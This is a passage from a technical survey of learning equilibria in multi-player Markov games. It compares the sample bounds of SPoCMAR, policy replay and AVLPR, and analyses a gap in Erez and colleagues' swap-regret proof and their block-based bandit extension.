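The proof compares the real game with an optimistic one, in which players incur no loss after reaching an unlisted state. Let π̂ be the output. In the optimistic game, π̂ is close to a CCE because the players have visited every listed state often enough to make the learners' regret and the estimation errors small. No joint policy gives any player a higher loss in the optimistic game than in the real one. The losses under π̂ are nearly the same in both games because π̂ rarely reaches an unlisted state.

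Suppose player 1 could often reach an unlisted state, which the algorithm ignores, by deviating alone. In the optimistic game, player 1 would incur no further losses after reaching that state. Since π̂ is nearly a CCE of the optimistic game, this deviation can save it only a little there, and at most slightly more in the real game. With the parameters in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, learning errors add at most 5ε/8 to a player's gain from deviating, and unlisted states add at most 3ε/16.

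#### Where the ε⁻³ comes from

The theorem gives an ε-CCE with probability at least 1 − δ after at most order

H¹⁰ · S³ · A · ι² / ε³

episodes, where ι = log(HSA/(εδ)). Each listed state needs J visits, with J of order H⁶A/ε² before logarithms. A cover policy may reach its state with probability as low as p/2, so the players run it for K = 8J/p episodes. The algorithm sets p = ε/(16H²S), which makes K of order H⁸SA/ε³. There are up to S + 1 policies for each of H steps, in about HS stages, and multiplying gives the bound.

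The third factor of 1/ε thus comes from p, which replaces β. A guarantee based on β fails if even one state is unreachable. SPoCMAR avoids this by setting its own threshold, but it needs more episodes as a result. The settings are very cautious. In the small example, p is about 0.0008, so the players run each cover policy for about 10,000 episodes per required visit, even though the first cover policy reaches x in 22% of its episodes.

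The proof also undercounts the test episodes in step 4. It defines their number as order S/p² per stage, which adds up to H⁵S⁴/ε² before logarithms, but the final calculation uses a smaller figure. The missing term exceeds the stated bound when S is larger than H⁵A/ε. A simpler test fixes this, because the players need each state's frequency only to within a constant factor, for which order 1/p episodes are enough.

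### Policy replay

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, V-learning with policy replay (VLPR), needs neither the list nor the threshold. It stores every joint policy it has computed. In iteration t, the players learn a new policy one step at a time, working backwards from the last step, and they reach each step by playing a uniform mixture of all the earlier policies. In the tabular version, each player runs an Exp3 learner in every state. The players then collect fresh episodes to estimate the value of the one-step policy they have just learned, and subtract a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits to the state under the mixture. The bonus makes a state more attractive the less the players know about it, whereas SPoCMAR would treat the state as either known or free of loss.

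The players reuse policies but not old data, because those data reflect outdated behaviour and outdated values of later states. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, independently developed the same idea and contrasted it with experience replay, which keeps adding new data to an old dataset.

The bonuses along a new policy's path bound its distance from a CCE. These bonuses are small if the policy stays in familiar states, so it is then nearly an equilibrium. If it visits unfamiliar states, adding it to the mixture makes those states familiar for later iterations. In the tabular case, the bonuses over T iterations add up to at most order H²·√(SAT), so the average distance from a CCE falls below ε after about H⁴SA/ε² iterations.

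This is a stronger property than low regret. The bound holds even if the deviating player chooses a different best response to each policy in the sequence, so most of the policies must be near-equilibria individually. With suitable constants, a policy drawn at random from the sequence is an ε-CCE with probability at least 0.99. The players can raise this probability to 1 − δ by producing several candidates and estimating how much a player could gain by deviating from each, which adds at most another factor of log(1/δ).

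#### From ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻²

VLPR relearns everything in every iteration, and iteration t takes on the order of H·t episodes. T iterations therefore take on the order of H·T² episodes, or H⁹S²A²/ε⁴ in the tabular case.

The accelerated version, AVLPR, relearns only when the mixture has changed substantially. With a rule based on doubling each state's visit count, this happens at most about HS·log T times. Relearning takes order H·T episodes, so with T = H⁴SA/ε² the total is

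H⁶ · S² · A / ε²

up to logarithms. This is smaller than SPoCMAR's bound by a factor of H⁴S/ε. It is larger than V-learning's by a factor of HS, which matches the number of times the players start again.

Cui and colleagues reach the same bound for Markov CCE and a bound of H⁶S²A²/ε² for Markov CE. Their Markov CE bound was the first that does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

### What the players must share

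Unlike V-learning, the Markov methods run correlated policies during learning. In SPoCMAR, players follow a cover policy by all picking the same past visit and repeating what they did on it, so they need a common string of random bits. They don't need to exchange messages, because they all see the states and so have the same visit counts and keep the same list.

VLPR works the same way. AVLPR also needs about log T rounds of very short messages so that the players can agree on when to relearn.

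The last column of the table gives each bound's value, without constants and logarithms, for the power-grid game of the previous section, with ten players, H = 5, S = 39, A = 3 and ε = 0.138.

| | Episodes for an ε-CCE | Shared during learning | Shared at execution | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central controller** | H⁴·S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² | Everything | One random draw per step | 3 · 10¹² |
| **V-learning** (not Markov) | H⁵·S·A/ε² | Nothing | A seed and a chain of linked draws | 2 · 10⁷ |
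| **SPoCMAR** | H¹⁰·S³·A/ε³ | Random bits | One random draw per step | 7 · 10¹⁴ |
| **VLPR** | H⁹·S²·A²/ε⁴ | Random bits | One random draw per step | 7 · 10¹³ |
| **AVLPR** | H⁶·S²·A/ε² | Random bits, a few messages | One random draw per step | 4 · 10⁹ |

In this game, SPoCMAR's bound is worse than the central controller's and becomes better only with 15 or more players. VLPR's bound is lower than SPoCMAR's, even though it scales with a worse power of ε.

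A Markov policy can also be large. SPoCMAR outputs a list of past joint actions for each state, with up to K(S + 1) entries per step. The players can shorten these lists by keeping a shared random sample of about H⁴/ε² entries per state, times a logarithmic factor. By a standard concentration argument, this changes each player's expected loss, and the expected loss of its best deviation, by at most order ε. Unlike V-learning's record, the shortened policy doesn't grow with the length of training.

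### Games with too many states to list

Policy replay also works when the players cannot visit every state. In the linear version of AVLPR, each player i has a known list of d features φᵢ(s, aᵢ) and estimates its action values as weighted sums of them. The method assumes that the expected loss plus the next value is linear in φᵢ, whatever the values at the next step and whatever linear policies the players use. A linear policy here is one that always picks the action with the best weighted sum of features.

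This assumption is demanding because a player's features must remain adequate as the other players change their behaviour. Requiring it for all Markov policies would be too restrictive, since Wang and colleagues show that the game would then be "essentially tabular", with only a small number of states where the choice of action matters.

Under the assumption, AVLPR finds an ε-CCE in on the order of d⁴H⁶m²A⁵/ε² episodes. With one feature for every state-action pair, d = SA and the bound contains S⁴A⁹, so the linear version is useful only if d is far smaller than the number of states. Cui and colleagues avoid the dependence on A, with a bound of m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴, but assume that the features are adequate for a class of policies that their algorithm defines implicitly. If the players have a simulator that can return to states already seen, m²d³H⁶/ε² samples are enough, according to *RL in Markov Games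 with Independent Function Approximation* (2024).

### The best bound so far

For tabular Markov CCE, the 2023 bound of H⁶S²A/ε² still appears to be the best at the end of 2026, and later work has mostly addressed other settings. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) studies linear games in which the transitions may differ from the nominal ones, and proves a regret bound of order d·A·H²·√T. If this bound still holds when the uncertainty shrinks to zero, setting d = SA would give about H⁴S²A⁴/ε² episodes in an ordinary tabular game, which would improve on AVLPR only when H² exceeds A³.

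The general lower bound of H³SA/ε² leaves a gap of a factor of H³S. Its proof uses one-player games, which always have an optimal Markov policy, so it doesn't settle whether requiring the equilibrium to be Markov increases the number of samples needed. The extra factor of HS over V-learning may be necessary, or it may result from relearning from scratch.

None of these bounds limits what the players lose while they learn. The theorem for VLPR is phrased as a regret bound, but it counts each computed policy only once. Most of the episodes go into replaying old policies and training new learners, and the bound leaves out the players' losses in those episodes.

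## Keeping regret low during learning with full feedback

Most algorithms for Markov games try to find an equilibrium directly because achieving regret that grows more slowly than T is intractable in general, as *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) notes. The lower bounds known in 2022, however, assumed that opponents may play arbitrarily. In July of that year, Erez and colleagues asked whether all players can have low swap regret when they run the same algorithm. They answered yes, but their proof for general Markov games contains an error.

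### What was published and what still stands

The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, has three main results. The table omits logarithms in the first two rows of the regret column and in every row of the error column.

| Setting | Published regret | Published CE error | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full feedback, any Markov game** | T^(3/4) | T^(−1/4) | Unproved |
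| **Bandit feedback, with reachability** | T^(8/9) | T^(−1/9) | Unproved, since it relies on the first result |
| **Full feedback, independent transitions** | log T | 1/T | Regret bound stands |

In June 2025, Erez and colleagues posted a revised version of their ICML paper with an addendum reporting an error in the original arguments. The abstract in the ICML proceedings still contains the general claim. Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing the 2025 version, describe its guarantee as limited to games in which players affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions.

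The general theorem is therefore best treated as an open conjecture. Most of its proof is still useful because it shows why regret is harder to control in Markov games than in normal-form games. The August 2022 text also has a gap in the step that bounds how much the players' policies change.

### The algorithm

Each player runs a separate swap-regret learner in every state, as in the CE version of V-learning. The learner is again Blum and Mansour's construction, with one copy of an ordinary learner for each action. With full feedback, the players need no value estimates, optimism bonuses or replay, and they update the learners in all states after every episode, including states they did not visit.

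After episode t, player i does the following in each state s:

1. It receives the exact action values Qᵢ(s, a; πₜ) for all its actions a.
2. It gives copy b the loss vector g_b, which is the vector of action values multiplied by πᵢᵗ(b | s), the probability with which it played b.
3. Copy b updates its proposed distribution q_b.
4. The player combines the proposals into one distribution, as in V-learning, and plays it in s in the next episode.

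The copies use optimistic mirror descent. Ordinary mirror descent moves a distribution towards actions with lower losses, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from its previous position. The optimistic version adds a second move, which treats the latest loss vector as a forecast of the next one. Each copy keeps a base distribution q̃ and computes

q̃ₜ = argmin over x of η·⟨x, gₜ⟩ + D(x, q̃ₜ₋₁),

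qₜ₊₁ = argmin over x of η·⟨x, gₜ⟩ + D(x, q̃ₜ).

Here ⟨x, g⟩ is the expected loss of the distribution x under the loss vector g, and η is the step size. Both minimizations are restricted to distributions that give every action a probability of at least γ. The forecast is good if the other players change their strategies slowly, and since they run the same algorithm, its design can influence how fast they change.

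The penalty D comes from the log-barrier, a function that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero:

D(x, y) = Σₐ [ x(a)/y(a) − 1 − log(x(a)/y(a)) ].

With this penalty, a single update can change an action's probability by only a small percentage. An action with probability 0.01 might move to 0.0101, but not to 0.1. This stability is central to the argument about path length. But it also means that an action whose probability has fallen to γ needs on the order of 1/(ηγ) episodes to recover.

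### Regret with unknown weights

Why doesn't low regret in every state immediately give low regret in the whole game? The value-difference lemma, a standard identity for decision processes, provides the link. For any rule φ that changes player i's policy,

Vᵢ(s₁; πₜ) − Vᵢ(s₁; φ·πₜ) = Σₛ wₜ(s) · Σₐ [ πᵢᵗ(a | s) − (φ·πᵢᵗ)(a | s) ] · Qᵢ(s, a; πₜ).

The weight wₜ(s) is the probability of reaching s when player i follows the changed policy and everyone else plays as in episode t. One proves the identity by switching from the old policy to the changed policy one step at a time and adding up the differences.

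We can check it with the numbers from the feedback table in the first section. Player 1 goes left and Yields, while player 2 goes left and Dares half the time. Player 1's action values are 61/140 for left, 69/140 for right, 3/7 for Yield and 1/2 for Dare. Suppose player 1 instead goes right and Dares. In s₁, which has weight 1, the switch raises the expected loss by 8/140. In x, it raises the expected loss by 1/14, but the changed policy reaches x with probability 0.1, so this contributes 1/140. The total of 9/140 matches the direct calculation, in which player 1's expected loss rises from 61/140 to 70/140.

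Summing the identity over all episodes splits the regret into one weighted regret per state. If the weights were constant, each weighted regret would be a fixed multiple of ordinary regret, so any algorithm with low ordinary regret would suffice. In a Markov game, the weights change whenever the other players change their policies. For swap regret, they also change with player i's own policy, because φ·πₜ depends on it.

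In V-learning, the weights come from a fixed formula, so the designers can tailor each learner to them. Here the player doesn't know the weights, so its learner has to work for all slowly changing weights at once.

#### Why the choice of learner matters

Erez and colleagues point out that follow-the-regularized-leader can have regret proportional to T even when the weights change very little in total. The algorithm chooses its distribution from the sum of all past losses, so a long stretch of irrelevant experience can outweigh recent evidence.

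The example game illustrates this. Over a million episodes, player 2 goes right and Yields in the first half, then goes left and Dares in the second half. We compare player 1's learner in x with the policy of going left and Yielding, which reaches x with probability 0.1 in the first half and 0.9 in the second.

Daring is better by 1/7 in the first half, and Yielding is better by 2/7 in the second. At the halfway point, Daring's total loss is lower by about 71,000, so follow-the-regularized-leader keeps playing Daring for roughly another 250,000 episodes, until the two total losses are equal. Its weighted regret in x is about −7,000 from the first half and +64,000 from the second, for a total of 57,000. Doubling the number of episodes doubles this total, although the weight still changes only once.

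Mirror descent starts each update from its current distribution and keeps no running totals. With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the probability of Yielding is at its minimum of 0.01 when player 2 switches, and it passes 1/2 about 3,500 episodes later. The weighted regret in x is negative over the whole run because the extra losses after the switch are smaller than the losses avoided by Daring in the first half.

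#### What changing weights cost

The general bound follows from a short calculation. For any permitted comparison distribution x*, one episode of optimistic mirror descent satisfies

⟨qₜ − x*, gₜ⟩ ≤ [ D(x*, q̃ₜ₋₁) − D(x*, q̃ₜ) ]/η + (η/2)·‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the largest entry in absolute value. Without weights, the D terms cancel when one adds up the episodes, leaving only the first and last. With weights, each intermediate term appears once with weight wₜ₊₁ and once with weight −wₜ, so the remainder is

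(1/η) · Σₜ (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) · D(x*, q̃ₜ).

The remainder is small if the weights change little and D stays bounded. To bound D, the algorithm needs the minimum probability γ even with full feedback, where there is nothing to explore. If some q̃ₜ gave an action almost no probability, the distance between q̃ₜ and an x* that favours that action could be very large. With the minimum, D is at most of order 1/γ.

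The policies' movement limits how much the weights change. Let dⱼᵗ be the sum over actions of the absolute changes in player j's action probabilities between episodes t and t + 1, in the state where this sum is largest. The path length is L = Σₜ Σⱼ dⱼᵗ, and the squared path length is L₂ = Σₜ Σⱼ (dⱼᵗ)². When policies move slowly, L₂ can be much smaller than L. For example, a player with dⱼᵗ = 0.01 in each of 10,000 episodes contributes 100 to L but only 1 to L₂.

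The weights change by at most H²·L in total, summed over states. Combining this with the mirror-descent inequality gives

Regᵢ(T) ≤ S·A²·log(1/γ)/η + 3·A·H²·L/(η·γ) + 4·η·m·S·A·H⁴·L₂ + 2·γ·A·H²·T.

The first term is the regret from learning from a uniform start, and the second is the regret from changing weights. The third measures the forecast error. The last accounts for deviations that never play some action, which the algorithm cannot match because it gives every action a minimum probability γ. The proof replaces each such deviation with the nearest permitted one and adds the difference in loss.

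Using estimated action values adds error terms, including one of order ε_Q·T/γ once the path length is bounded. The bandit version has to keep these terms small.

### Bounding the path length

The bound is useful only if L grows much more slowly than T. Ordinary mirror descent does not guarantee this, because with step size η a policy can move by order η in every episode. L may then reach order η·T, which makes the second term of order T/γ.

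In normal-form games, optimism improves regret from order √T to order log T. In Markov games, Erez and colleagues needed it to get any regret bound that grows more slowly than T. They adapted an argument for normal-form games that Ioannis Anagnostides, Gabriele Farina and others published in 2022.

The argument starts from an inequality with a negative term. Let Rᵢ(s) be player i's swap regret in state s when all episodes count equally, and let dᵢᵗ(s) be the change in its policy there. With exact action values, the paper states that

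Rᵢ(s) ≤ A²·log(1/γ)/η + 4·η·m·H⁴·L₂ − Σₜ dᵢᵗ(s)²/(576·η·A).

A player's own movement thus lowers the bound on its regret, while everyone's movement makes the losses harder to forecast and raises it. The next step is to add the inequalities for all players and states. With

η = 1/(96·H²·m·√(S·A)),

the sum of the positive movement terms is at most a quarter of the size of the negative ones.

A lower bound on the left-hand side then turns the inequality into a limit on movement. Swap regret is never negative, because one available rule replaces every action with itself and saves exactly nothing. Therefore

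0 ≤ m·S·A²·log(1/γ)/η − L₂/(768·η·A), and so L₂ ≤ 768·m·S·A³·log(1/γ).

If this is correct, the squared path length hardly grows with T. The argument would fail for external regret because external regret can be negative, as in the Stall example, where every fixed policy did worse than the player. The proof therefore requires the swap-regret learner even if the goal is only a CCE.

#### From path length to T^(3/4)

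The regret bound contains L as well as L₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, L is at most √(m·T·L₂), which is of order √T up to logarithms. Ignoring everything except T and γ, the regret is then at most

√T/γ + γ·T.

A larger γ lets the players respond faster to changing weights but forces them to play bad actions more often. The two terms are equal at γ = T^(−1/4), where both are T^(3/4). With the other quantities included, the paper sets γ = m·H·√S·A·T^(−1/4) and obtains regret of order m·H³·√S·A²·T^(3/4), again up to logarithmic factors.

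By the argument in the first section, the uniform mixture π̄ of the policies played would then be a CE with respect to Markov deviations, with error of order m·H³·√S·A²·T^(−1/4). Reaching error ε would take on the order of m⁴·H¹²·S²·A⁸/ε⁴ episodes.

The constants are also large. The theorem requires T ≥ 16·m⁴·H⁴·S²·A⁸, which is about 17 million episodes in the two-step example. The leading term of the regret bound has a factor of 10,000, so the bound falls below the trivial bound of H·T only after more than 10²⁵ episodes. Choosing γ to account for this factor would reduce the number of episodes considerably, but the theorem would still describe how regret grows rather than give realistic training times.

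### The gap at the minimum probability

The path-length argument compares each copy with a distribution that the algorithm does not permit. Under the rule that changes nothing, copy b always proposes action b, so every other action has probability 0. The inequality for mirror descent covers only comparison distributions that give every action at least γ.

Erez and colleagues handle this problem earlier in the paper, when bounding regret, by moving to the nearest permitted distribution and adding a term of order γT. In the appendix on path length, they apply the inequality directly to the forbidden distributions without adding that term.

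The omission would be harmless if swap regret against permitted rules were also never negative, but it can be negative. Suppose one of two actions loses 0 and the other loses 1, and the losses switch halfway through the run. A player who always gives the better action probability 1 − γ has an expected loss of γ per episode. A permitted rule must replace each action with the other with probability at least γ. Even the best such rule raises the average loss to 2γ(1 − γ), so the player's regret against it is −γ(1 − 2γ) per episode. With γ = 0.01, the total regret over a million episodes is −9,800.

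#### What a direct repair would cost

One can repair the inequality in the same way as the regret bound, by adding 2·γ·A·H·T for each player and state. Carrying this through the calculation changes the result to

L₂ ≤ 768·m·S·A³·log(1/γ) + 16·γ·A^(3/2)·√S·T/H.

In the two-step example with T = 10⁸, the recommended γ is 0.16, which makes the first term about 90,000 and the second about 720 million. Two players' squared changes add up to at most 8 per episode, so L₂ cannot exceed 800 million even without the repaired bound. The repaired bound therefore barely restricts how far the policies move.

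A different γ doesn't solve the problem. Once γT is the larger term, L₂ is of order γT and L can be of order T·√γ. The cost of changing weights, which is L/γ up to constants, becomes

T/√γ,

and this is never less than T. If γ is instead as small as 1/T, the extra term in L₂ is harmless, but the cost of changing weights is √T/γ, or T^(3/2). Reducing the step size η fails for the same reason, because the cost is then of order T/√(ηγ).

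The original argument for normal-form games avoids this conflict because the weights are constant and the algorithm needs no minimum probability. The proof can therefore compare each copy with a distribution within about 1/T of always proposing b. This adds only a constant to the losses over the whole run and a factor of log T to the initial penalty. Weights that change require a much larger γ, and no single value works for both halves of the Markov-game proof.

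The T^(3/4) bound could still be true, because the example concerns one player facing prescribed losses. When all players run the algorithm, their play might still stabilize for a reason the proof doesn't capture. The gap would explain why the guarantee now covers only independent transitions, although it may not be the error the authors had in mind in 2025.

### When players do not affect one another's transitions

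The result that still holds is for games with independent transitions, in which a player's actions can change the other players' losses but not which states they reach next. For example, drivers who choose their own routes can slow one another down without changing where the others go. The two-step game doesn't have independent transitions, because player 2's choice between left and right changes player 1's chance of reaching x.

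With independent transitions, only the losses of the induced decision process change from episode to episode. A fixed comparison policy therefore reaches each state with the same probability in every episode, so the weights wₜ(s) are constant and the term containing L/γ disappears from the regret bound.

Without that term, there is no reason to keep γ large. Setting γ to 1/T makes the regret from playing bad actions a constant and turns log(1/γ) into log T. The correction to the path-length argument is also only a constant, so L₂ is still of order log T. Every remaining term is of order log T or smaller, so the published regret bound holds despite the gap in the general proof.

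Under this bound, the uniform mixture of the policies played is a CCE with error of order (log T)/T, which shrinks much faster than the 1/√T error of standard learners in normal-form games.

Erez and colleagues also state the 1/T rate, up to logarithms, for correlated equilibria. When a player's policy changes, applying the same action-replacement rule to it gives a different policy, which may reach the states with different probabilities. The weights for swap regret can therefore change even when no other player affects the transitions. Extending the rate from CCE to CE thus takes an additional argument, beyond constant transitions, to control these changes.

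### Other conditions that allow low regret

Players can also keep regret low during self-play in two-player zero-sum games. Chen-Yu Wei and others showed in 2021 that, with full feedback, the players' current policies approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2). Their algorithm combines optimistic updates with value estimates that change slowly. Erez and colleagues note that this convergence implies regret of order √T for each player. The result relies on the zero-sum structure, so it does not carry over to general-sum games.

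Wenhao Zhan and others showed in 2022 that a player can keep regret low in a general-sum game, even against arbitrary opponents, if the opponents reveal their complete policies after every episode. But the computing time grows with the number of policies in the comparison class. With A actions in each of S states, there are A^S deterministic Markov policies, so the method is impractical for the comparison used here.

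## Replacing full feedback with estimates from blocks of episodes

Under bandit feedback, the players have to estimate the action values that full feedback would give them. To make this possible, Erez and colleagues have all players keep their policies fixed for a block of B episodes, estimate their action values from the losses they observe, and then make a single update of the full-feedback algorithm.

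The published swap-regret bound of order T^(8/9) comes from applying the conversion to the T^(3/4) bound for full feedback, which is unproved, so the T^(8/9) bound is conditional for now. The conversion itself doesn't depend on the T^(3/4) bound. It works for any full-feedback method that tolerates small errors in the action values and gives every action a probability of at least γ.

### Estimating action values from a block

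While all policies stay fixed, each player's induced decision process stays fixed too, and the B episodes are independent draws from the same distribution. Whenever player i takes action a in state s, its total loss from there to the end of the episode is a random number with mean exactly Qᵢ(s, a; π). The estimate is the average of these totals:

Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = (1/n) · Σ (player i's loss from s to the end of the episode),

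where the sum runs over the n episodes of the block in which player i took action a in s. Each episode provides one sample for each of the H states on its path.

The formula in the 2022 text of Erez and colleagues divides by B instead of n, and its sum stops one step too early. Dividing by B multiplies each estimate by the frequency with which the player tried the action, which makes the losses of rare actions look too small. Suppose that in the two-step example both players go left 95% of the time, player 1 Dares in x 5% of the time, and player 2 Dares half the time. They reach x in about 82% of episodes, and player 1 Dares there in about 4% of all episodes. The correct action values are 1/2 for Daring and 3/7 for Yielding. Dividing by B would give about 0.02 and 0.33, so player 1 would switch to Daring, the worse action.

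This looks like a mistake in the formula, because the paper's proof treats the estimate as an average over visits. Yorulmaz and colleagues, who also use blocks, divide by the number of visits and set the estimate to 0 if there were no visits.

Dividing by B times the probability of reaching s and choosing a would also correct the formula, but the player doesn't know the probability of reaching s. Counting visits avoids the need for it.

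### How long a block must be

With reachability constant β and minimum action probability γ, a block contains on average at least γβB visits to each state-action pair. The actual number could be lower by chance. A standard concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least

γβB/2 − log(mSAT/δ)

for all players, pairs and blocks at once.

Each sample lies between 0 and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N such samples is off by more than ε_Q with probability at most 2·exp(−2N·ε_Q²/H²). With

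N = H²·log(mSAT/δ)/(2·ε_Q²)

visits, this probability is small enough to cover all the estimates that the players make during the whole run. A block of length

B = 2·H²·log(mSAT/δ)/(γ·β·ε_Q²)

provides that many visits, with room to spare.

In the two-step example with γ = 0.05, ε_Q = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a billion episodes, each pair needs about 5,600 visits. The rarest pair may occur only once in 200 episodes, so a block of 1.1 million episodes would give it enough visits on average. The formula makes each block four times as long, about 4.5 million episodes, so the players update 222 times.

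The players don't communicate, but they must all start and end their blocks at the same time. If one player changed its policy partway through a block, the others would be averaging losses from two different decision processes. The players also need to use the same B, which depends on β, the number of players and the length of the run, so they must know these quantities, or suitable bounds on them, before they start.

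### What blocking does to the regret

Since the policies don't change within a block, a given deviation saves the same expected amount in each of its B episodes. The total regret is therefore B times the regret summed over one episode per block. If the full-feedback algorithm has regret at most R(K) after K updates, the blocked version has regret at most

B · R(T/B)

after T episodes.

A term proportional to K is unaffected, because B·(T/B) = T. A term of order √K becomes √(BT) because the learner makes T/B updates instead of T, so blocks of 100 episodes make it ten times as large.

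The bound that Erez and colleagues state for estimated action values has three main terms. Leaving out everything except K, γ and ε_Q, it is

√K/γ + ε_Q·K/γ + γ·K.

The first and last terms carry over from the previous section and account for changing weights and for actions that the player would rather not take. The middle term comes mostly from the path length. When the estimates contain errors, the policies may keep moving in response, and the bound on the path length grows by 2·ε_Q·K/H². This movement changes the weights, which multiplies its contribution by a factor of 1/γ. The errors also directly distort each player's comparison of actions, but this adds only order ε_Q·K.

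Converting this bound to blocks gives √(BT)/γ + ε_Q·T/γ + γ·T. Inserting the block length, again without H and logarithms, gives

√T/(ε_Q·γ^(3/2)·β^(1/2)) + ε_Q·T/γ + γ·T.

### Where T^(8/9) comes from

More accurate estimates require longer blocks, so ε_Q lowers one term as it raises another. The first two terms are equal at

ε_Q = (βγT)^(−1/4),

where both are T^(3/4)·β^(−1/4)·γ^(−5/4). A larger γ reduces these terms but increases γT. All three are equal at

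γ = (βT)^(−1/9),

and each is then β^(−1/9)·T^(8/9).

With these settings, ε_Q is (βT)^(−2/9), each block lasts on the order of T^(5/9)/β^(4/9) episodes, and the players make about (βT)^(4/9) updates. If they play 1,000 times as many episodes, they make only about 22 times as many updates.

With the remaining quantities included, the regret is of order

H^(22/9) · S^(1/3) · A^(14/9) · m^(2/3) · β^(−1/9) · T^(8/9)

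up to logarithms. Dividing by T gives the error of the resulting CE, which shrinks as T^(−1/9). Reaching error ε would take on the order of

H²² · S³ · A¹⁴ · m⁶ / (β · ε⁹)

episodes. Halving the error multiplies the number of episodes by 512. By comparison, the dependence on β is mild, since a state that is ten times harder to reach only makes the run ten times longer.

#### The cost of blocks and the cost of the minimum probability

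Removing some terms from the same calculation shows how much each part of the method adds to the exponent. The table leaves out β.

| Feedback and exploration | Terms to balance | Best regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact values, no cost from γ** | √T | T^(1/2) |
| **Exact values, with γ** | √T/γ + γT | T^(3/4) |
| **Blocks, no cost from γ** | √T/ε_Q + ε_Q·T | T^(3/4) |
| **Blocks and γ, but each visit to a state tests every action** | √T/(ε_Q·γ) + ε_Q·T/γ + γT | T^(7/8) |
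| **Blocks and γ, with one action tested per visit** | √T/(ε_Q·γ^(3/2)) + ε_Q·T/γ + γT | T^(8/9) |

A regret of √T would rise to T^(3/4) with either blocks or the minimum probability alone. The full-feedback method already has regret T^(3/4), and estimating from blocks raises it to T^(7/8). Having to wait for rare actions raises it slightly further, to T^(8/9).

Better exploration within a state would help little. Even if a player saw the outcome of every action whenever it visited a state, the exponent would fall only from about 0.889 to 0.875. Most of the increase in the exponent comes from having few updates and imperfect estimates, and the factor 1/γ magnifies the effect of both.

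### The published bound in the two-step game

Erez and colleagues also give the bound with an explicit constant. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, each player's swap regret is at most

7002 · H^(22/9) · S^(1/3) · A^(14/9) · m^(2/3) · β^(−1/9) · (log(mSAT/δ) · log T)^(1/9) · T^(8/9).

The two-step example has m = 2, S = 4, A = 2, H = 2 and β = 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the theorem's conditions hold once T reaches about 9·10¹⁵ episodes. But no player can lose more than 2 per episode, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 2T. We find this threshold by setting the bound equal to 2T and raising both sides to the ninth power. The table shows each factor's contribution to T as a power of ten, both for this threshold and for an average regret of 0.1 per episode.

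| Factor in T | Bound falls below 2T | Average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7002⁹ | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| H²²·S³·A¹⁴·m⁶ | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 1/β | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logarithms | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Target average regret (2 or 0.1), to the power −9 | −2.7 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | **51.5** | **63.4** |

The bound therefore becomes informative after about 3·10⁵¹ episodes and guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 2.5·10⁶³. At 3·10⁵¹ episodes, the theorem's settings give blocks of about 10²⁶ episodes, in which the players estimate their action values to within about 10⁻⁹. The players make about 2.5·10²⁵ updates, which is in line with the full-feedback bound, as that bound also became informative only after more than 10²⁵ episodes.

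The two totals are large mostly because of the constant, 7,002, and much of that constant comes from a poor choice of γ. The first two terms contribute 7,000, and the minimum probability contributes only 2. Making γ about 40 times larger would balance these contributions better and reduce the constant to about 150, which would lower the totals to about 10³⁶ and 10⁴⁸ episodes without any new idea in the proof. However, the derivation omits a factor of H from the term for estimation errors. Restoring it with the published settings would multiply the original totals by 30 to 40.

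These figures are guarantees and do not predict how the algorithm would behave in this game. The proof has to cover every game with the same m, S, A, H and β, including games where all players' policies change as much as the bounds allow and every state is as hard to reach as β permits. It also adds up the worst case of each step, although these may never occur together. Because of the ninth power, a bound that is ten times too large makes the number of episodes a billion times too large.

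The experiments of Yorulmaz and colleagues suggest that much shorter blocks can be enough in practice. They ran their own blocked algorithm on four small Markov games, with 1,000 blocks of 500 episodes each. In all four games, the most any player could gain by deviating from the mixture of past policies, averaged over 20 runs, decreased during the run. Every state had a probability of at least 0.05 of occurring, and the algorithm divided a total minimum probability of 0.05 among a player's actions. The guaranteed expected number of visits to the rarest state-action pair was therefore less than one per block, far too few for an accurate estimate. The algorithm aims for low external regret and uses a different penalty from the log-barrier, so the experiments are evidence about blocks in general and don't test the T^(8/9) bound.

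### Blocks with other full-feedback results

The conversion gives a better result in games with independent transitions, where external regret still has a bound of order log T. Erez and colleagues state that bound only for full feedback. With blocks, the terms to balance are B·log T, ε_Q·T and γT. The estimation error no longer has a factor of 1/γ, because the weights are constant. Setting ε_Q and γ to (βT)^(−1/4) gives regret of order β^(−1/4)·T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the other quantities. The error of the resulting CCE shrinks as T^(−1/4), so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/(β·ε⁴) episodes.

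Regret bounds are also worse with bandit feedback in two-player zero-sum games. Erez and colleagues report that the algorithm of Chen-Yu Wei and others has regret of order √T with full feedback, but T^(7/8) with bandit feedback and a similar reachability assumption. They also cite a T^(2/3) bound by Yi Tian and others for zero-sum games with unknown transitions. But that bound compares a player's losses with the value of the game, which is what the player could guarantee against a perfect opponent, and not with the best policy in hindsight.

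For general-sum games, Yorulmaz and colleagues combine blocks with a different full-feedback method, whose guarantee doesn't rely on the unproved T^(3/4) bound. Their number of episodes grows as ε^(−(H + 10/3)), compared with ε^(−9) here, so it grows more slowly for horizons of up to five steps. With two steps, it grows as ε^(−16/3), which corresponds to regret of order T^(13/16). With six or more steps, the T^(8/9) regret bound here would be better if it were proved. It would also give a CE instead of a CCE.

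## What minimum reachability demands and when it fails

The block method works only if every state keeps turning up, whatever the players are doing. Erez and colleagues secure this by assuming β-reachability. There must be a constant β > 0 such that, for every choice of Markov policies by the m players,

Pr(the episode visits s) ≥ β for every state s.

Minimum reachability must hold under all joint policies, including those in which all agents try to avoid state s. It is therefore a demanding property of the environment.

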